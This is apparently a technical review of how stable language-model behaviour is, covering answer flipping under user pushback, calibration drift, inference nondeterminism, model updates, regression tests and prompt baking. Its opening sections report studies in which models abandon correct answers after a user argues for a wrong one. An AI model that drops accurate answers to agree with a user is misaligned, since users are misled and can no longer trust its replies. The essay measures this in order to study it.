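A user who says "I think that's wrong" may be right, so a model should sometimes change its answer. A useful test has to count both the errors the model corrects and the right answers it abandons.

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, showed it an argument for a wrong option and asked again. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Qwen3.5-35B 17.5%. When the prompt also claimed that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session, the rate rose by 7 points on average.

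*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports how often eight open models gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones when challenged. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion weights, gave up 31% of its right answers, about four times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. The two rates were about equal in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the correction rate was somewhat higher in the 14-billion-weight model.

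A challenge can lower a model's accuracy even if it reverses right and wrong answers at the same rate. If the model gets 80 of 100 questions right and the challenge reverses a fifth of each, it loses 16 right answers and gains 4.

The user's wording also changes the result. Huang and Zhang compared each user comment with an otherwise identical request without it, which controls for a model changing its answer just because it has to answer again. On 240 short moral cases, GPT-5 mini's rate of reversing its verdict rose by 38 points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 5 points when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points respectively. Neither comment had an effect on Claude Opus 5. A test that uses only "Are you sure?" could therefore rank the models quite differently from one in which the user states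 an opinion.

Both comments had an effect nearly 40 points larger on cases where a model's answers had varied before any challenge. Moral cases have no agreed right answer, so these reversals aren't errors. But if the same is true of factual questions, users have the most influence on the questions the model is least certain about, which are also the ones where developers want it to abstain reliably.

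Models under pressure from a user sometimes abstain instead of agreeing. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, an insistent user raised abstention by 41 points for gpt-oss and 21 points for Qwen3.5, with almost no change for Gemma. However, the insistent message asked the model to confirm a claim, and a reply that it could not confirm the claim counted as an abstention, so the request itself may have caused much of the increase.

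Stated confidence also becomes less reliable when a user tries to change the model's answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small open models questions from three datasets and then tried to persuade them to change their answers. After one such message, the calibration error (ECE) was higher in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, it rose from 0.22 to 0.42. If a developer sets a confidence cut-off using first replies, it may therefore let through too many errors later in the conversation. The researchers also trained a small probe on the frozen models' internal activity from both turns, and its error stayed below 0.10.

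Neutral follow-up questions, such as a request for more detail, seem to matter less. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by about 3 points over five turns, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed by less than one point. The study used only 15 questions per model, so this is weak evidence.

### Identical requests

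At temperatures above zero, a model can answer a prompt one time and abstain the next because of sampling alone. If it abstains on a question 60% of the time, the probability that it abstains on all five of five identical requests or answers all five is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling, but replies to the same prompt can still differ. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 replies included 80 different texts. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

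The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The reply a user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two have almost the same score. Once two replies differ by a token, each continues from a different context.

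*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 configurations and found that replies changed with the batch size and with the number and version of the graphics processors. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning models are especially sensitive because a small early difference can change the reasoning that follows.

Software can prevent this by always adding the numbers in the same order. With this fix, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running open models. Customers of a closed model cannot install such a fix themselves.

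Eighty different texts can still agree on the facts, since Queens is part of New York City. Rounding should affect abstention mainly when the model is almost evenly balanced between answering and abstaining. It makes a reply unrepeatable but no less accurate on average.

### How stable prompted traits are

Small changes to the request probably cause more variation than rounding. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, using a test called PERSIST. They gave models personality questionnaires with answers from 1 to 5, in 250 random orders and with up to 100 paraphrases of each question. The abstract reports 25 open models and more than two million responses, while the methods section lists 29 models, including two closed ones. Most experiments used temperature zero. The earlier questions and answers usually stayed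 in the context, so changing the order also changed the context for each question.

Even in models with more than 400 billion weights, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3. A model that answered 4 nine times out of ten and 3 once would have a standard deviation of 0.3. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. That is a strong conclusion from variation of this size, though some questions and models varied more.

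Prompts clearly changed the models' average answers. Models told to act as a teacher or a Buddhist monk scored lower on traits such as manipulativeness. The monk prompt also made answers less variable, whereas a prompt describing a person with schizophrenia made them more variable. Keeping earlier questions in the context made answers less variable in the four largest models but more variable in the 19 smaller ones. Reasoning before answering made answers more variable in most cases.

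PERSIST measured how models describe themselves, which may not match how they behave, and it did not test abstention. Its results still suggest that a prompt can shift a model's typical answer without making its answers to the same question consistent.

### When the provider replaces the model

After an update, the developer's prompt goes into a model with different weights, so the same words can have a different effect. OpenAI published these results for an older and a newer model on SimpleQA:

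| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model abstained on about half of the questions and lost almost no accuracy. If the two models had given the same answers wherever both replied, the change would be equivalent to withholding 65% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones, a targeting score (J) of about 0.57. This comparison is rough because the models are different, but the score is well above the 0.11 that I-CALM achieved with GPT-5 mini on a revised version of the same test. An update can evidently change abstention more than a carefully designed prompt does.

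A stern warning against guessing that was written for o4-mini might make the newer model abstain far too often. Nobody seems to have tested such a prompt on these two models, but the abstention instruction that Li and colleagues tested had much less effect on Qwen3-14B after further training on mathematics. As early as 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported large differences between versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released three months apart.

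A prompt often shifts behaviour in the same direction across different models. I-CALM's norms and the penalty stated in the *Nature* experiment both did, although the size of the effect varied widely. It is reasonable to expect the same across versions of one model, but this is an inference.

Providers also change what they want their models to do. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranked expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification above giving confident information that might be wrong. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. A developer's prompt that corrects an old default may be unnecessary or too strong under a new one.

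### What a developer can do about updates

Many providers let customers request a dated version of a model instead of using its general name. Zhu and Yuan, for example, recorded identifiers such as "gpt-5.4-0429" and warned that the names of closed models may later refer to something else. Pinning a version lets a developer postpone an update until they are ready. The provider can still withdraw the old version, whereas a developer who runs an open model can keep the weights indefinitely.

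A provider could also change a model without announcing it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that detects a switch to a cheaper or less precise version by comparing outputs that should be identical. A single difference doesn't prove that the model changed, since an unchanged model can produce 80 different texts from the same request.

A regression test, which repeats the same questions after every change, shows whether behaviour has shifted in ways that matter. It should include:

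- questions the model can answer, to detect needless abstention;
- questions that have no answer or leave out a necessary detail, to detect made-up answers;
- hard factual questions that the old version often got wrong, because a model may recognize unanswerable questions and still guess at obscure facts.

The developer should choose the first group from questions that the old version answered correctly in several runs. A single correct answer may be a lucky guess, and including lucky guesses would make the new version look worse than it is. The test should use the full system prompt and place some questions late in a conversation or after a user's objection.

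Comparing the old and new versions question by question makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that on 400 questions, the new version abstains on 30 that the old one answered and answers 10 that the old one abstained on. If the update had made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and the two counts would typically differ by about √40 ≈ 6. The actual difference of 20 is more than three times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Running the old version twice shows how many replies change without any update.

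After a model update, the developer also has to recalculate any confidence cut-off by running the new version on the labelled questions. Suppose that answers with a stated confidence of 90% were right 90% of the time in the old version but are right only 70% of the time in the new one. The old cut-off then lets through three times as many errors at that level of confidence. Its statistical guarantees also no longer hold.

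### Writing the prompt into the weights

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, make a prompt's effect permanent by training the model to behave as if the prompt were always there. The method works in three steps:

1. Give the original model the prompt u and a variety of questions x, and record its replies y.
2. Give a copy of the model the same questions and replies without the prompt.
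3. Adjust the copy's weights until its probabilities for each next token match those of the original model with the prompt.

Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that described the effect of masking, summed over all tokens t:

loss = Σₜ D( P(yₜ | u, x, earlier tokens) ‖ P′(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) )

P stands for the original model and P′ for the copy. Suppose the prompt makes a model begin with an abstention 60% of the time and with an answer 40% of the time, while the copy without the prompt does so 10% and 90% of the time. The divergence at this token is

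0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 0.75

and it falls to zero when the copy also abstains 60% of the time. Nobody has to label right and wrong answers, because the prompted model provides the target. To save computation, the researchers trained a small set of additional weights, often in as little as five minutes.

On questions held out from training, the baked models came within 8% of the prompted originals at following instructions. When the prompt contained worked examples, accuracy on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming was within 1.4% of the prompted model's. Accuracy on unrelated tests fell by at most 3.4%. Stopping the training early weakens the prompt's effect, which is hard to do by rewording the prompt.

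Bhargava and colleagues also report that baking a prompt makes its influence fade less over long conversations. However, training does not guarantee that an effect will last. *DIAL* (2026) trained a method for steering a model towards a chosen concept and found that the effect weakened over ten turns, even though the method steered every token. Including earlier conversation turns in the training largely prevented the decline.

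A baked model doesn't need the prompt in each new session, but baking changes the model's weights. The developer therefore needs access to the weights and has to repeat the training for each new model. Baking also copies the mistakes the prompt causes, because it trains the model to imitate whatever the prompted model did. If the prompt made the model withhold half of its right answers, a perfectly baked copy would withhold them too.
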